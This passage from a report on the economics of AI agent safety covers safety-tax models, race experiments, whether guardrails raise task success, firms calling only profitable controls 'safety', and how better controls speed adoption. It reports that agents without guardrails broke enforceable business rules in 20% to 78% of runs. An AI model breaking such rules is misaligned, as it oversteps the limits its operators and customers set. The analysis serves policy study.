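- performance p = B × x^β
- odds of causing no disaster s = A × y^α × p^(−θ)

When the tax, θ, is positive, better performance makes safety harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues think θ could be negative, so that better performance makes safety easier, where customers buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars. If a developer multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both 0.5, doubling all spending lowers the odds by 29% if θ is 2, but raises them by 68% if θ is −0.5. Growth in AI spending can therefore make the world safer or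 more dangerous depending on θ, which nobody has measured for agents.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back.

There is a little evidence from human behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step. An unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, but found no difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their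 opponent had made one. They also tended to do so when they fell behind, though the evidence for this was weaker. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how companies treat risks to other people.

An airline choosing a safety gate for its AI agent could face a mild version of the problem if buyers compare agents by raw success, even though it isn't racing to build a transformative technology. On Toolathlon, for example, Soteria would make Opus look worse to those buyers but better to buyers who compared compliant success.

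### Does safety pay for itself?

McKinsey argues that investment in responsible AI is "not a tax on innovation". In its survey, organisations that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report large benefits from AI, including an effect of more than 5% on operating profit. But a company that can spend that much is probably large, with a big AI programme, so it might have reported those benefits anyway.

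Controlled experiments are better evidence, and some support the optimistic view. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that agents without guardrails broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs. Rule-checking programs stopped those violations, and task success was no lower on any of the three benchmarks. Task success clearly rose on one of them, CAR-bench, but GPT-5's gain on τ²-bench was indistinguishable from chance.

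Other controls, including CaMeL, the verifiers that Sah and colleagues tested, and the ordinary guardrails in He and colleagues' retail tests, clearly didn't improve performance enough to make up for their drawbacks. The optimistic argument is strongest for cheap programs that enforce business rules an agent often breaks.

Even there, the benefit may not last. People interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that rules and fallbacks built for weaker models later held back stronger ones. Once a model rarely breaks the cancellation policy, a gate that enforces the policy adds little to the completion rate. The gate may still prevent an occasional expensive mistake, but a manager who installed it to raise the completion rate might see no reason to keep it.

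#### Gains from reliability rules may not extend to misuse

Most of the measured gains come from rules that help an agent do what both its user and its company want. Safeguards against misuse seem unlikely to show similar gains. A gate that blocks a wrongful cancellation stops a run that would have failed anyway, but a classifier that interrupts legitimate security work stops a run that might well have succeeded. When the classifier correctly stops an attacker, there is no legitimate task to complete. The best a company can hope for from these safeguards is therefore a small loss in measured capability.

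Still, developers can shrink that loss, as Anthropic did by retraining its classifiers and passing flagged requests to another model. Adding a rule to an existing gate is also cheap. In Soteria's airline tests with Opus, planning cost about $0.019 per turn of conversation and running the agent about $0.010, while the rule checks needed no model calls. A shop that already has a gate to stop wrongful refunds could add a ban on exporting its customer database with little work beyond writing the rule. This doesn't help with misuse that a simple rule can't detect, such as a disguised request for help with a dangerous experiment.

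#### Companies may call the profitable controls "safety"

A company could install only the controls that raise its agent's completion rate and still advertise the agent as safe. The gaps in the AI Agent Index would make this hard to detect. These controls would still do some good, since one that protects an airline customer's booking helps the customer whatever the airline's motive. The danger is that buyers and regulators would assume the agent also has protections that it lacks. Developers could reduce that danger by publishing which actions they check, how often violations get through and how the agent performs under attack. But disclosure doesn't make it profitable to add a control that protects only third parties. A company will usually add one only if the law requires it or a customer insists.

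#### Better agents spread faster

If many companies don't use agents because they lack controls, good controls will lead to more use of agents. For example, if a gate cuts violations from 22 to 2 per 100 tasks and the company then gives the agent 15 times as much work, total violations rise from 22 to 30, and any harm the gate doesn't check for rises fifteenfold.

Total harm should be weighed against the usefulness of the additional tasks and the mistakes employees would make if they did them instead. Withholding controls also might not slow adoption much. In Sinch's survey, 62% of large enterprises already had agents in production, and the teams that "run with our eyes closed" evidently didn't wait for controls. These arguments are weaker for rare disasters, because every additional agent adds some risk that no rule anticipates. Limiting what each agent can access, as Vercel did with read-only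 access, reduces the damage even from mistakes nobody foresaw.
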